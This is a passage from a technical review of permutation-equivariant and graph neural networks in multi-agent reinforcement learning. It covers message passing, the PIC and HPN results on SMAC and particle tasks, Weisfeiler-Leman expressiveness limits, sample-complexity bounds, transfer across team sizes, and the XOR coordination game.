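where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. Each neighbour sends a message, which φ computes from both nodes and the edge. Node i adds up the messages, and ρ combines the total with the node's old vector. As in Deep Sets, all nodes share φ and ρ, and a mean or a maximum can replace the sum.

The round is permutation-equivariant. Suppose a permutation σ renumbers the nodes, and every edge keeps its features and its two end points.

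1. Node σ(i) now has the vector that node i had. Its neighbours are the nodes σ(j) for which j was a neighbour of i.
2. It therefore receives the same messages as node i did, perhaps in a different order, and the sum ignores the order.
3. ρ receives the same two inputs, so the new vector of σ(i) equals the old result for i.

Like other equivariant layers, rounds of message passing can be stacked, and pooling at the end gives an invariant output. The proof requires the edges to be permuted along with the nodes. A rule that links agents within ten meters of each other meets this condition, but a rule that always links agent 1 to agent 2 does not, because it depends on how the agents are numbered.

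### Deep Sets and self-attention as graphs

The earlier designs differ in their edges and in what a message may depend on.

| Network | Edges | Message from j to i |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | None | None, since the network pools the nodes only once, at the end |
| Global-Local layer of Xu and colleagues | Every pair | w(xⱼ), the same for every receiver |
| Self-attention | Every pair | aᵢⱼvⱼ, with a weight that depends on both nodes |
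| Graph attention | Chosen pairs | aᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights that add up to 1 over the neighbours |

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, derives the third row by writing self-attention as message passing on a complete graph, one with an edge between every two nodes. Message passing can compute the softmax even though the weight of j also depends on all the other nodes. Each neighbour j sends exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ and exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), and node i sums each over its neighbours and divides the first total by the second. This omits the scaling by √d_k, which does not affect the argument. Conversely, a transformer with a mask is a graph attention network, so REFIL removes edges when it hides the entities that an agent cannot see.

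### What explicit edges add

Edge features supply relations that the network would otherwise have to compute. Suppose three marines stand at positions 0, 2 and 9 on a line, two enemies stand at 5 and 12, and a marine can shoot up to a distance of 6. Each marine sends each enemy a 1 if the distance on their edge is at most 6, and a 0 otherwise. The first enemy, at distances 5, 3 and 4, receives a total of 3. The second, at distances 12, 10 and 3, receives 1. After one round, each enemy's vector contains the number of marines that can fire at it, which is useful for concentrating fire. A Deep Sets network can produce the same counts only if its summed vector encodes the positions of all the marines.

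In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026), the features of each edge are the relative position, distance and relative velocity of two agents. An edge exists only while the agents are within communication range, so the graph changes as they move. After the graph layer, each agent's vector goes through an output network that depends on the agent's own dynamics.

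Some edges represent which agents can communicate while the team acts, whereas in the usual setting each agent acts only on its own observations. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that many learned communication methods, including CommNet and TarMAC, are graph networks with the agents as nodes. Some other methods, such as BiCNet, use a recurrent network to combine messages, so their results depend on the order of the messages.

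Information travels one edge per round of messages. If five robots stand in a line and each can message only the next, a warning from the first takes four rounds to reach the last. Adding rounds extends the range of communication, as Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out, but each round requires another exchange of messages before the robots can act. The review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a sparse graph saves computation but delays information from distant agents.

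A complete graph over 100 agents has 100 × 99 = 9,900 directed edges, while a graph that links each agent to its six nearest neighbours has 600. The sparse graph may still be slower on a graphics processor, because self-attention runs as a few dense matrix multiplications, which the hardware is built for, while sparse message passing has to look up each node's neighbours and collect their vectors. Joshi writes that graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train at typical sizes, except on very sparse or extremely large graphs. Sparse edges are therefore unlikely to save time for a marine with eleven entities in view, but they matter more for physical robots, which have to send a radio message for every edge.

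### PIC: a critic built from graph layers

PIC, the permutation-invariant critic that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-documented early use of graph layers for permutation symmetry in multi-agent reinforcement learning. It replaces MADDPG's critic and leaves the agents' policies as plain two-layer networks, so any gain must come from better value estimates during training.

Each agent is a node, and its first vector joins its observation and its action. One layer computes

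hᵢ′ = ReLU(hᵢW_self + (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} hⱼW_other).

The critic applies two such layers with 128 units each, takes the maximum of each component over the agents, and passes the result through a fully connected layer to compute the value.

Liu and colleagues use a complete graph, which makes the layer simpler than it looks. The sum over the other agents is the total over all agents minus agent i's own vector, so the expression inside the ReLU equals

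hᵢ(W_self − W_other/N) + (1/N)(h₁ + … + h_N)W_other.

On a complete graph, PIC's graph layer is the equivariant layer of Zaheer and colleagues, which adds a term for each agent's own features to a pooled term shared by all agents. The messages do not depend on the receiver, and the edges have no features. PIC on a complete graph is thus a Deep Sets network in graph notation, and its results measure the value of a permutation-invariant critic, not of pairwise messages.

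The tests used four tasks in a simulator of moving particles. Two of them, cooperative navigation and its mixed version with small fast agents and big slow ones, were introduced earlier. In the third, slow predators try to catch faster prey, and in the fourth, agents push a large ball to a landmark. The table shows the average reward at the end of training over five runs, for the ordinary critic, the same critic trained on shuffled copies, and PIC.

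| Task | Agents | Ordinary critic | With shuffling | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| Navigation | 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| Navigation | 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| Navigation | 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| Navigation | 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |
| Chase | 6 | 26 | −25 | 177 |
| Chase | 100 | 19,894 | 28,741 | 99,391 |
| Pushing | 6 | −562 | −673 | −402 |
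| Pushing | 30 | −3,500 | −3,762 | −3,117 |
| Mixed navigation | 100 | −121,563 | −130,028 | −94,324 |

Liu and colleagues summarize the gain as 15% to 50%, but their results vary more widely. In navigation, PIC reduces the penalty by 2% with three agents, 69% with 15 and 13% with 200. The difference is not statistically significant with three agents (p = 0.19) and only just significant with 200 (p = 0.048). Shuffling the data usually helped little and sometimes made results worse.

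The ordinary critic also grows with the team. With 100 agents it takes 3,100 inputs, 31 per agent, so its first layer alone has 3,100 × 128 = 396,800 of its roughly 413,000 weights. PIC has about 46,000 weights in total, so comparisons in the largest teams mix the effect of symmetry with that of network size. The six-agent comparison is cleaner because the two critics are almost the same size. Excluding bias terms and output layers, the ordinary critic has 40,192 weights and PIC has 40,704, and PIC still cuts the navigation penalty by 14%.

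In the mixed task, PIC also receives the learned group attributes. Like an agent ID, an attribute only adds a fixed offset in the first layer, but the ReLU then lets the same observation have different effects for fast and slow agents. With 100 agents, the penalty was 22% smaller than with the ordinary critic.

Liu and colleagues also tried sparse graphs in which each agent has an edge only to its nearest neighbours. These figures come from the best policy of each run, with 15 agents, or 16 in the mixed task:

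| Task | 2 neighbours | 6 neighbours | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −2,162 | −2,059 | −1,977 |
| Chase | 3,014 | 3,163 | 10,239 |
| Pushing | −2,370 | −2,270 | −2,225 |
| Mixed navigation | −2,635 | −2,552 | −1,820 |

The complete graph performed best in every environment, by a wide margin in the chase task. A critic is used only in the simulator, where radio range doesn't limit it, so removing edges only discards information. The published formula may also have made the sparse graphs perform worse than necessary, because it divides by the number of agents instead of the number of neighbours. With six neighbours among 15 agents, the pooled term is only 0.4 times the neighbours' mean.

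### HGAP: graph attention inside the agent

An agent's own network needs to be invariant to the order of the entities in its input, and when the enemies are reordered, its attack outputs need to be reordered in the same way. The graph network that Hao and colleagues tested on SMAC had the invariance but not the equivariant attack outputs.

The Hyper Graphical Attention Policy network (HGAP; Lin and Lee, 2024) treats the entities that an agent observes as a graph and uses graph attention to obtain invariant values where order should not matter and equivariant ones where it should. Unlike HPN, it can also relate entities to one another before pooling. Lin and Lee found HGAP effective and efficient on several multi-agent benchmarks. Their ablations also support its ability to adapt, transfer, and reduce the difficulties of seeing only part of the state.

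Like UPDeT, a graph network has one vector per entity after the last round, which makes equivariant outputs easy to produce. In *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024) compute the score for targeting an enemy from that enemy's node, and the choice between moving and attacking from the agent's own node. A new enemy adds a node and an action but no new weights. They point out that an ordinary network placed after the graph layers would lose this property.

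### Six robots in a ring or in two triangles

Edges also describe the shape of a network, but message passing cannot distinguish all shapes. For example, if six robots have identical observations, it cannot tell whether their communication links form one ring of six or two separate triangles. In the ring, a warning from one robot can reach the whole team. With two triangles, it can reach only the three robots in the same triangle, so a robot should move to restore contact between the groups.

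1. All the robots start with the same vector h.
2. In both networks, each robot receives two copies of the message φ(h, h). Its new vector is ρ(h, 2φ(h, h)), which is the same for every robot in either network.
3. The next round again starts with equal vectors, so they stay equal after any number of rounds. Pooling six equal vectors gives the same result for the ring as for the triangles.

No choice of weights can avoid this. Using a complete graph with the linked pairs marked does not help either, because in both cases every robot receives two messages from linked robots and three from the others. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) states the general rule that message passing cannot distinguish two graphs of the same size if all node features are identical and every node in both graphs has the same number of neighbours.

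The first-order Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), a procedure for comparing graphs, marks the exact limit of message-passing networks' ability to tell graphs apart. It first colors each node according to its features. In every round, two nodes receive the same new color only if they had the same color and their neighbors had the same collection of colors. If two graphs end up with the same number of nodes of each color, no message-passing network can give them different outputs. Morris and colleagues point out that communication methods built on graph networks have the same limit.

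### When distinct features are enough

Message passing may fail to distinguish the ring from the triangles even when some robots have different features. For example, if the robots are labelled A, B, C, A, B, C around the ring and A, B, C in each triangle, every robot in both networks has one neighbour with each of the other two labels.

A graph network can tell the ring from the triangles if all six robots have different labels. When each robot passes on the labels it has received, after two rounds a robot in the ring has five labels, including its own, and a robot in a triangle has three. Morris and colleagues show that with a unique ID for every agent, a graph network can approximate any equivariant function of the graph. As with other individual labels, the drawback is that the network has to learn that all 6! = 720 ways of assigning the IDs are equivalent.

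Alternatively, each agent can add freshly drawn random noise to its observation, which makes ties between agents almost impossible. Morris and colleagues prove that the network can then approximate any equivariant function to any desired accuracy, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Every agent's noise comes from the same distribution, so the symmetry still holds on average, though not for a single draw.

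Geometry can often distinguish arrangements of robots that message passing over the links alone cannot. Suppose six robots form either a regular hexagon or two separate equilateral triangles, with all sides of length 1. Distances along the links do not help, because every robot has two neighbours at distance 1. *Directional Message Passing for Molecular Graphs* (2020) describes the same problem in chemistry, with one cyclohexane molecule and two cyclopropane molecules whose bonds are slightly stretched, and solves it by using the direction of each bond. Robots can use relative positions in the same way. If each message is the vector from the receiver to the sender, the two vectors a robot receives form an angle of 120° in the hexagon and 60° in a triangle. Their sum has length 1 in the hexagon and √3 ≈ 1.73 in a triangle, so one round of messages is enough to tell the arrangements apart.

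The 1-WL limit should therefore seldom matter for agents that know where their neighbours are. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, also found that the 1-WL test could identify almost all graphs in most standard datasets. The limit matters when observations are poor, as in Box Pushing, a task built by Morris and colleagues. Robots attached to a box cannot see around themselves and can talk only to adjacent robots. They must find out whether they hold one large box, which eight robots have to push together, or two small ones, which need four each. 1-WL cannot distinguish the communication graphs of these two cases.

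In these experiments, IDs and noise improved performance on tasks that required the extra expressive power, but they could slow learning and lead to worse policies on easier tasks. It is therefore sensible to check whether a task needs that power before adding them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) recommends the same check for more powerful graph networks in general.

In multi-agent path-finding, crowding causes a different problem. When many robots compete for the same corridor, attention over neighbours spreads its weight thinly among them. *Pairwise is Not Enough* replaces edges with hyperedges, each of which can join a group of robots. Its network of 1 million parameters beat the previous best learned method, an 85-million-parameter model, after training on a hundredth of the data.

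### Rotating the scene is a different symmetry

Some graph networks also build in rotational symmetry. Renumbering the robots leaves the physical scene unchanged, but turning the scene by 90° changes it, and the best movements turn by 90° too. This symmetry requires an environment with no preferred direction, so a slope, wind or an off-center wall can break it. Bousias and colleagues note that permutation-equivariant methods use the fact that agents are interchangeable but ignore the geometry of the problem, and their method uses both.

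In McClellan and colleagues' network, each node has an ordinary vector and a position-like vector. Messages depend on positions only through distances, which rotation leaves unchanged. The network updates the position-like vectors with weighted sums of the differences between them, so they rotate with the scene. On SMACv2's Terran battles, this network reached a 40% win rate after about 1.25 million steps, compared with about 5 million for a plain graph network. The numbering of the units affects neither network, so the gap reflects the added geometry.

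A rotation can also reorder a list of actions without relabelling any agent. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (Bou Chaaya and Bennis, 2026) studies roadside base stations that choose among radio beams pointing in different directions. If the vehicles' positions rotate around the stations, the best beams move to different places in the list. The paper's message-passing policy has this rule built in, and it outperformed standard approaches by more than 50% in simulation.

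## Measured gains in learning speed, final performance and new team sizes

In 2023, Hao and colleagues compared most of the designs described so far on four SMAC maps. They trained plain QMIX and seven variants that deal with entity order. Each variant had five independent runs of about 10 million environment steps. At regular intervals the agents played 32 test battles without exploring, and the published curves show the median win rate of the five runs.

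Every variant ran in PyMARL2, a code base whose tuned version of QMIX had beaten the original QMIX and several of its successors. A gain over this baseline is therefore unlikely to have come from comparing against a poorly tuned method.

### Seven variants on the same maps

The table shows how Hao and colleagues rank the variants, next to the errors from their test of predicting the product of two whole numbers.

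| Design | Place with QMIX | Place with VDN | Error in the product test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPN (generated weights) | 1 | 1 | 6.34 |
| DPN (selected weights) | 2 | 2 | 119.54 |
| Self-attention (UPDeT in SMAC) | 3 | 3 | 49.12 |
| ASN with matched attack outputs | 4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary network | 5 | 4 | Not tested |
| Graph network | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7 | Not tested |
| Deep Sets | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7 | 1,401.23 |
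| Ordinary network with shuffled data | 6 to 8 | 5 to 7 | 1,495.55 |

The methods ranked second to fourth perform similarly, and with VDN even HPN and DPN are almost equal. The lookup table, which had an error of only 0.37 in the product test, has no counterpart in SMAC because distances and coordinates vary continuously.

HPN comes first in both tests and shuffling comes last or ties for last, but the order in between differs. Attention clearly beats DPN at predicting products, while DPN does at least as well as the attention-based UPDeT in SMAC battles. In the product test, a network only has to output one number that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. In SMAC, a marine's network also has to output attack values that are reordered when the enemies are. The appendix does not specify the Deep Sets network behind the figure of 1,401.23, so its embedding may not have been strictly linear.

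On 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, the Deep Sets and graph variants won almost no battles, partly because they compute fixed attack outputs from pooled inputs. In the 2022 version of the study, Hao and colleagues also used the map 3s_vs_5z, where three ranged stalkers face five melee zealots. Shuffling improved on plain QMIX there, and ASN did worse than it had on other maps. The 2023 comparison of the seven variants omits this map.

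### A quarter of the steps

On 5m_vs_6m, Hao and colleagues report that HPN cut the number of environment steps needed for an 80% win rate "by a factor of 1/4" with both VDN and QMIX, which most naturally means a quarter as many steps. This reduction is useful because simulation is often the slowest part of training, but the factor of four is far smaller than the 17,280 possible orderings of one marine's view. An ordinary network is exposed to only a small share of those orderings in SMAC, because every battle on a map starts in the same way.

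Final performance also rose. In the results published with *pymarl3*, the code released for the 2023 paper, HPN-QMIX has a win rate of 100% on nine of ten hard and super-hard maps and 98% on the other, 6h_vs_8z.

A team that truly wins 98% of its battles can still score 100%, because it wins all 32 test battles with probability 0.98³² ≈ 0.52, and the median of five such runs is 100% in about 54% of evaluations. The small gap between 6h_vs_8z and the other maps may therefore be noise. SMAC also has little room left to show that a newer design wins more often than HPN, though it can still show that a design learns faster.

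The numbers also depend on the version of StarCraft II. In the notes to WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's official code, the developers warn that performance is not always comparable between versions. The original SMAC experiments used version 4.6.2, and the HPN results come from version 4.10. The gap between the 70% that Samvelyan and colleagues measured for QMIX on 5m_vs_6m in 2019 and HPN's 100% therefore cannot be credited entirely to symmetry. The curves for QMIX and HPN-QMIX in the 2023 study are the fair comparison because they come from the same code.

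### Ruling out network size

Hao and colleagues controlled for HPN's size with the enlarged ordinary network mentioned earlier. The counts cover the agent network alone.

| Map | Ordinary | Enlarged ordinary | HPN | UPDeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 30,412 | 109,964 | 72,647 | 96,294 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 36,175 | 121,487 | 98,375 | 96,582 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 32,206 | 113,550 | 76,935 | 96,342 |

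With QMIX, the enlarged network did no better than the small one and sometimes did worse. With VDN, it did worse on 5m_vs_6m and better on the other two maps, but stayed below HPN on all three. So size alone does not explain HPN's lead over the ordinary network, or over UPDeT, which has more parameters than HPN on two of these maps and almost the same number on the third.

In the published *pymarl3* commands, plain QMIX receives each agent's previous action on the SMAC maps, but HPN-QMIX does not. The commands also raise HPN's number of "heads" to two on 3s_vs_5z and 6h_vs_8z and leave it at the default elsewhere. Both networks receive an agent ID, so HPN's results come from agents that the network can tell apart. These details are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in learning speed, but a strict test of the architecture would hold them fixed.

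The gain holds across several learning algorithms. HPN improved QPLEX, a value-based method with a more flexible mixing network, on hard and super-hard SMAC maps, and it improved MAPPO. On 5m_vs_6m, it improved the pairwise method CASEC in runs of two million steps.

HPN-VDN beat tuned plain QMIX on most of the eight maps where Hao and colleagues compared them, so a better agent network made up for a much simpler way of combining the agents' values. HPN-QMIX performed at least as well as HPN-VDN, even though its mixing network depends on the order of the agents. On these maps, the symmetry of the agents' networks seems to have mattered more than the symmetry of the mixing network.

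### Random battles, particles and football

The random battles of SMACv2 are a better test of order-free networks than SMAC. Hao and colleagues compared HPN-VDN with plain VDN on three five-unit SMACv2 scenarios, one for each of the game's races, and HPN-VDN learned faster and won more often in all three. This comparison is also cleaner than the one on SMAC because the published commands for SMACv2 give both networks the same inputs.

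The test was easier than standard SMACv2, where each unit sees and shoots only within a cone and has to turn to gather information. Hao and colleagues let units see and shoot in all directions, as in the original SMAC, because their method does not address exploration. They also left out UPDeT, ASN and the other order-aware designs, so the experiment shows a gain over slot-based VDN but not how the symmetric networks compare with each other.

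On the particle tasks, Hao and colleagues put HPN into the critic of MADDPG and compared it with PIC, MADDPG trained on shuffled copies, and plain MADDPG. HPN did best in cooperative navigation with 6, 100 and 200 agents and in a chase with three predators, over five runs each. This supports the claim that the input layer helps by itself, because the experiment has no equivariant attack outputs. The 200-agent runs lasted only about 300,000 steps, compared with about 1.5 million for 100 agents, so they are stronger evidence of faster early learning than of a better final result.

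The football experiments use two short scenarios from Google Research Football: three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, and a harder counterattack. A team earned 100 for winning, lost 1 if the ball or one of its players returned to its own half, and got nothing otherwise. Such sparse rewards make coordination hard to discover. Averaged over five runs, HPN-QMIX won far more often than QMIX and CDS-QMIX, which adds agent-specific modules to a shared network so that the players behave differently. Neither baseline has the permutation symmetry, so the football results again don't show whether hypernetworks work better than attention.

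### Deep Sets does well as a critic

Deep Sets did poorly on SMAC but well in experiments that Li and colleagues reported in 2021. They tested a Deep Sets critic with two hidden layers on cooperative navigation with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents and on a task in which the team pushes a ball. They compared it with an ordinary critic and a graph critic like PIC, all with about the same number of parameters. Over five runs per method, Deep Sets learned faster or reached a higher reward at every team size. With three agents, it beat the graph critic even with fewer parameters.

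Two differences explain much of the contrast. A critic returns a single team value, so it avoids the problem that limited Deep Sets in SMAC, where the agent needed one output per enemy. The critic also had hidden layers, whereas the SMAC variant embedded every entity with one shared layer. The SMAC result is therefore evidence against only that particular Deep Sets agent.

One version of Li and colleagues' method also has a centralized actor, which sees more than a decentralized one. But a second version with decentralized actors kept the advantage, so the extra information does not fully explain it. The lead over the graph critic is harder to interpret because, on a complete graph, PIC's layers are also of the Deep Sets type. The gap probably comes from details such as the pooling function and the arrangement of the layers.

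### Results since 2023

Later papers, including one by Hazra and colleagues, use HPN as a baseline. In 2025, Park and colleagues reported that SPECTra outperforms both UPDeT and HPN on SMACv2 and Google Research Football. The versions with VDN give a more direct comparison of the agent networks than those with QMIX-style mixing, because SPECTra's order-free mixer may account for part of the gain in the latter.

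In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested their centralized equivariant policy on cooperative navigation, SMAC and a simulated warehouse. They added it to QMIX, QPLEX and two actor-critic methods, with five seeds each. Training lasted about 10 million steps on SMAC and 40 million on the other tasks.

Their most informative experiment on symmetry compares two centralized policies that receive the same joint observations. One is an ordinary network and the other uses the equivariant Global-Local layers. Both have three layers of the same width and no recurrent memory, and both are trained with QMIX.

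| Agents | Parameters, ordinary network | Parameters, equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,900 | 11,650 |
| 5 | 13,530 | 12,040 |
| 8 | 23,720 | 13,190 |

The equivariant policy earned more reward at all three team sizes. With four agents, the two networks are almost the same size and have the same information, so the gain there comes from the network's structure.

The comparisons with decentralized methods are less clear, because the centralized policy sees every agent's observation while it acts. In cooperative navigation, Xu and colleagues also hid the agents from one another to make the task harder, so the baseline agents could not see where their teammates were heading, while the centralized policy could largely work it out. The largest improvement in best final reward was 169 with four agents, 327 with five and 958 with eight. This growth may reflect the rising value of knowing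 where the other agents are as much as the value of symmetry.

In the smaller of two warehouses, the centralized policy raised the average reward of QPLEX and MAPPO by more than 200%. It beat the previous best published score of 27.85 (standard deviation 19.71), set by a decentralized transformer method. The best single QPLEX model scored 23.20 without the centralized policy and 44.57 with it, a gain of 92%. Because the averages rose more than the best scores, some runs without the centralized policy probably learned very little, and the policy probably made training more reliable as well as improving the best results.

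On SMAC, the centralized policy did better than the decentralized one on four super-hard maps, including one with a narrow corridor where units get in each other's way. On 27m_vs_30m, both ended at a 100% win rate, and the centralized policy's only gain was faster early learning. Xu and colleagues prove that the centralized policy network has at most twice as many parameters as a decentralized one of equal width and depth.

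That policy is symmetric only in the agents. It still reads each agent's observation as one long vector with a fixed slot for every ally and enemy. HPN treats the entities within an observation as a set but has each agent decide separately. The two designs therefore remove different redundancies, and neither study combines them.

A small regression test in the same paper compares pooling methods. For each of 5, 10 or 20 items, the network had to output the item's own numbers plus the mean, sum or maximum over all items. Mean pooling worked best even when the target was the sum, provided the layer had no tanh, and max pooling worked best when the target was the maximum. Xu and colleagues had expected the pooling method that matched the target to work best each time. With a fixed number of items, the mean and the sum contain the same information, so the mean's advantage must come from training,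 where it keeps the pooled values small.

### What a smaller class of functions guarantees

Experiments measure the gain on particular tasks. Theoretical analyses try to determine how much less data a symmetric network needs in principle, usually by first counting the functions or inputs that the symmetry removes.

Li and colleagues count the inputs by summing over the number of different states that the agents occupy, which gives the same totals as the earlier stars-and-bars formula.

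A covering number relates more directly to the number of training examples needed than a count of inputs does. It is the smallest number C of functions such that every function in a class is within a distance r of one of them at every input. With n independent examples, the gap between a predictor's error on those examples and its error on new ones is at most of order √(log C / n), so a smaller covering number gives a better guarantee from the same data.

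Duan and colleagues (2023) apply this to networks that predict the equilibria of games, and show that equivariant predictors have smaller covering numbers than general ones. Orbit averaging shows why the number cannot rise:

1. Take C functions g₁, …, g_C that cover the original class, so every f is within r of some g.
2. Average both f and g over all orderings. The difference f̄(x) − ḡ(x) is then the mean of m! differences between f and g, each no larger than r. Putting the outputs back in their original order changes their positions and not their sizes.
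3. Every averaged function f̄ is therefore within r of some ḡ, so at most C functions cover the symmetric class.

The argument does not show how far the covering number falls, but a lookup table gives an extreme case. If each entry is between 0 and 1, covering one entry to within r takes about 1/(2r) values, so covering a table with M entries takes about (1/(2r))^M functions. The number of examples needed for a given guarantee scales with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to M. For five entities with 30 possible values each, ignoring order reduces M from 24,300,000 to 278,256, so the same guarantee needs about 1/87 as many examples.

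A neural network should gain less from permutation symmetry than a lookup table would, because it already generalizes between similar inputs. The bounds also assume independent examples, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide, since the agents' behavior determines which situations they see. The bounds therefore support the direction of the measured gains but cannot predict their size, such as the fourfold saving on 5m_vs_6m.

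### Convergence with many agents

The learning algorithm that Li and colleagues prove to converge is mean-field PPO. It treats the team as a distribution of agents over states, which is exact in the limit of infinitely many identical agents. The actor and the critic are both Deep Sets networks with mean pooling. After K rounds of updating, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimal one by at most a constant times

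1 / ((1 − γ)√K),

where γ is the discount factor. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Both networks have two layers, training changes only the first, and its weights stay within a fixed distance of their random starting values.
- The critic's class of functions contains the true value function of every policy that the actor can represent.
- Rewards are bounded, and the states and actions are spread out enough that few of them fall near the point where a given ReLU unit switches on.
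- The number of agents, the widths of the networks and the number of updates per round are all large enough.

The last condition is the demanding one because it requires the number of agents to grow as K³, the critic's width as K² and the actor's width as K⁶. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds, 64 times as many agents, a critic 16 times as wide and an actor 4,096 times as wide. The actor's width must also grow with the square of the number of joint choices. In this formulation, a choice assigns an action to every possible state, so ten states and five actions allow up to 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) choices.

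More agents help because the network has to estimate an average over the whole population, and each agent is one sample from it. The part of the critic's squared error that comes from this sampling shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents halves it. Li and colleagues call this a blessing of many agents, in contrast to the usual curse. Once N is large enough, the amount of training data needed no longer depends on N.

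Five marines are far from this regime. The theorem also does not cover partial observations, since it assumes the agent can draw as many samples as there are agents from the true distribution of states. With 15 or more agents, Li and colleagues switched from PPO to MADDPG because it learned faster, so their results at 15 to 200 agents support the Deep Sets critic but do not test the convergence theorem.

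### Accepting a new team size

A network with shared weights can process a team of any size, but this does not mean that it plays well at a size it has never met. Hao and colleagues tested a weaker property with HPN-VDN. They trained a policy on a small battle, loaded its weights into a larger one, and continued training. A second policy learned the larger battle from scratch. They did this for three pairs of maps:

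- 5m, with five marines on each side, to 12m, with twelve on each side.
- 5m_vs_6m to 8m_vs_10m.
- 3s_vs_3z, with three stalkers against three zealots, to 3s_vs_5z, with two more zealots.

The pretrained policies were better starting points in all three cases. These are warm starts, because the policy keeps learning at the new team size. The comparison also leaves out the training steps spent on the small battle. Those steps add little if the small battle is quick to learn or if one pretrained policy is reused for many larger tasks, but a fair total would include them.

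A policy moved to a new team size needs some retraining even if it already chooses the right actions. SMAC scales its rewards so that a won battle yields about 20 regardless of the number of units. VDN adds up the agents' values, so at the start of a battle that the team will win, an agent's value averages about 20/5 = 4 in 5m and 20/12 ≈ 1.7 in 12m, ignoring discounting. Weights trained on 5m therefore start with values about 2.4 times too high for 12m. Dividing every value by the same number would not change which action is best, so the agents may still fight well while training corrects the scale.

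The inputs also shift with team size, because HPN sums its embeddings. In 12m, a marine that sees every unit sums the embeddings of 11 allies and 12 enemies, compared with 4 allies and 5 enemies in 5m.

A network that runs on a new team size can still play very badly, as MARL-GPT's failure in ten-against-ten battles showed. HPN avoids one likely cause of that failure, a fixed list of actions, because it generates the weights for attacking a new enemy from that enemy's features.

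Park and colleagues nevertheless classify HPN as unable to scale, even with VDN, because its architecture depends on the number of agents. The three warm starts show that HPN's entity layers have no such limit. The agent ID may tie the network to a team size, since the commands in *pymarl3* switch it on and a learned ID input needs separate weights for every agent. With QMIX, the objection does hold for both HPN and UPDeT, because the weights of the ordinary mixing network depend on a fixed number of agents. VDN, or a mixing network such as SPECTra's, is therefore more practical for transfer.

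Xu and colleagues claim only that their network's structure does not depend on the number of agents. In cooperative navigation, doubling the team from four to eight raises the full policy network from 28,357 parameters to 29,893, and the small increase comes from longer observations. They do not establish how a network trained at one team size behaves at another. In SMAC, a trained network could not be used with a different number of units without changing its input, because each agent's observation grows with the number of units and the first layer has to grow with it.

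Training can also follow a curriculum that starts with few agents and adds more as the team improves, as Park and colleagues do with SPECTra. They cite earlier work on Dyma-CL, a curriculum method that uses graph networks, in which even simple algorithms such as VDN learned large tasks more efficiently with a curriculum than from scratch. A curriculum needs an architecture that can carry its weights from one stage to the next, and it gives the network practice at several team sizes.

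## Identical agents that must act differently

An equivariant network gives two agents different outputs only if something in its input distinguishes them. Some tasks require identical agents to act differently. Two robots that meet at a doorway should not both go first, and two transmitters should not choose the same channel. The smallest example is the XOR game. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) uses it as a test. Two players each choose one of two actions, once, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The players observe nothing that distinguishes them.

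### Why a symmetric team wins at most half the time

The limit follows in four steps.

1. The joint policy is equivariant. If two agents swap observations, they also swap action probabilities.
2. The two agents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their observations and memories leaves the whole input as it was.
3. After the swap, the network must return the same probabilities as before, because its input is the same, and it must also return them in swapped order. Both agents therefore choose action 0 with the same probability p.
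4. The agents sample their actions independently, so their choices differ with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This is at most 1/2, which it reaches at p = 1/2.

In the version with n agents and n actions, the team earns a reward only if all the actions are different. If every agent independently chooses action a with probability p_a, this happens with probability n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n. The probabilities add up to 1, so their product is largest when they are equal, and the team earns the reward with probability at most n!/nⁿ.

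| Agents and actions | Highest chance that all actions differ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.0024 |

The problem is easier when there are more actions than agents. If five agents each choose independently and uniformly among 20 channels, they all choose different channels with probability (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16)/20⁵ = 0.58.

Training cannot raise these limits, because they hold for every choice of probabilities. Agents that always take their most probable action never win, because they all take the same one. Patil and colleagues tested six existing methods, including MAPPO and QMIX. All six won 0% of games when the agents acted greedily. When the agents sampled their actions, they won 50% of games with two players and 22% with three.

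Shared weights and identical observations are enough to cause this failure in MAPPO and QMIX, even without permutation-equivariant layers. Equivariance also prevents a network that reads all the agents' observations from distinguishing the agents by their position in the list.

### How often agents are exactly exchangeable

In most simulated tasks, two agents rarely have the same observation, because they stand in different places. Patil and colleagues provide some evidence of this in a foraging task where food reappears at random locations. Their method performed about as well without its tie-breaking mechanism as with it, which they attribute to the differences between the agents' surroundings. Exact ties are more likely when observations contain little information, as with the robots in Box Pushing that cannot see around themselves, or transmitters that know only the list of channels.

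Agents with nearly identical observations can also coordinate poorly. If two agents in the XOR game choose action 0 with probabilities that differ by δ, their chance of winning is at most (1 + δ²)/2, so a difference of 0.2 raises the maximum only from 50% to 52%. A network can learn to turn a small difference in observations into a large difference in behavior, but its output must then change steeply between very similar inputs.

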